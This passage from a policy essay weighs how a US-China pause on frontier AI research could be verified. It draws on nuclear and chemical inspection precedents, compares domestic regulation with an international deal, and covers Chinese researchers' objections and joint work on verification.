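The row on research is the least certain. Chemical inspectors question staff and nuclear inspectors ask about research, but neither has had to decide whether a few hundred lines of code improve an AI model. I expect the two rivals would argue most over the third row, where the host regulator could save the foreign inspectors a lot of work but could also steer them.

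The work in the last column is hard to staff. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute in third countries. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Neither an American nor a Chinese regulator can enter a Thai data centre without permission, so a deal between the two rivals would also need Thailand's authorities to cooperate.

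### National measures or an international deal first

Amodei, who thinks a general pause is infeasible, would start with companies and national law. Lifland quotes measures from the second *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay that include mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous training inside companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A national regulator could verify most of this without China's cooperation.

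Lifland supports several of these measures but thinks they would gain too little time. In the AI Futures Project's model, such a waiting period starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

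The disagreement is therefore less about the first step than it may appear. *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation, but a month after its publication Lifland and colleagues wrote that starting domestically may be good. They think slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. They would then move to an international system as early as possible.

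The dispute depends on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks better policy might, in the best case, extend it beyond two years. The United States might therefore manage alone if a year or two of careful work is enough, but not if the work takes many years, as Lifland believes. Nobody has good evidence about the time required, so the case for an international deal relies as much on a judgement about safety research as on one about diplomacy.

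A domestic pause might persuade China that the United States would keep a deal, or persuade it to wait while the American lead shrank. IFP would rather extend that lead through tighter controls on chips and manufacturing equipment, and use it as leverage. But those controls could make Beijing see inspection as another way to hold it back. I don't think the precedents settle which approach would work better. Outside pressure opened Chinese audit papers to American inspectors, but a company's accounts matter far less to the Chinese state than the country's most advanced AI.

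### Chinese conditions for a joint pause

*Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, is sceptical of Anthropic's call for a coordinated pause. They note that the company filed for a stock market listing three days before making the call, and that a pause could protect its position. They also raise practical objections that would apply whatever Anthropic's motives.

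A joint pause would need enforcement by states, common verification standards and independent bodies to apply them. The Fudan researchers find none of these in place. A company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally, and state research would be even harder for outsiders to monitor. They cite the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight technology companies to put AI on classified networks. The example is strong because a Chinese inspector would have no access to those networks, and an American regulator might not either.

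They also argue that AI research is too dispersed for any pause to cover everyone. The argument is more convincing for small experiments than for the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips. The researchers speak for a university, not the Chinese government, but their conditions closely match those of American writers who want a deal.

Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that each country could check. It divides the methods into three groups, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says that these vary in maturity. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, describes a dialogue that has produced three reports on AI terminology.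 Shared terms matter because two governments cannot compare their declarations if only one counts post-training as training.

### Whether a national system makes later inspection easier

Past cases suggest that national systems help foreign inspectors if governments build them with inspection in mind. Argentina and Brazil were already keeping shared accounts of their nuclear material when the IAEA arrived. Chemical inspections in the United States started late because the national system for them did not exist. Britain had to replace Euratom's inspectors when it left the community. It announced its departure in January 2017 and took until January 2021 to start its own system, even though its nuclear companies had kept suitable records for decades. An AI regulator starting from nothing might also need four years, unless an emergency sped up the work.

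The most useful early step for AI may be the audited compute reports that Lifland proposes. If companies started them before a halt, foreign inspectors would later have a baseline for checking companies' claims, and staff who knew how to read the logs. Given the margin of error that Dean and Larsen expect, the reports would help inspectors find suspicious sites but would not prove that training had stopped.

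A national system can also hinder international inspectors. If American auditors install meters that only American companies have examined, Chinese inspectors will want to replace the meters. Each government may classify the records it collects, and officials who have spent years building a system may resist changing it for foreigners. Even accurate national records are of little use to inspectors who cannot search beyond them, as Iraq showed.

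Governments could avoid some of these problems by letting rival experts test the equipment and formats from the start. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends doing the technical preparation even when a political agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange of verification experts. Harack and colleagues also think early research and national policy can make later agreements easier. Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1976 governments set up a group of scientific experts in Geneva to study how to detect underground explosions. The group ran international trials of its methods, so when negotiators completed a test-ban treaty twenty years later, they had a tested design for the treaty's monitoring network.

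AI verification has far fewer people to draw on. IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on its technical side, even by some optimistic counts. IFP wants American and Chinese officials to use their existing dialogue to discuss which verification methods each would accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the auditing. They could do this before either government agreed to a halt.
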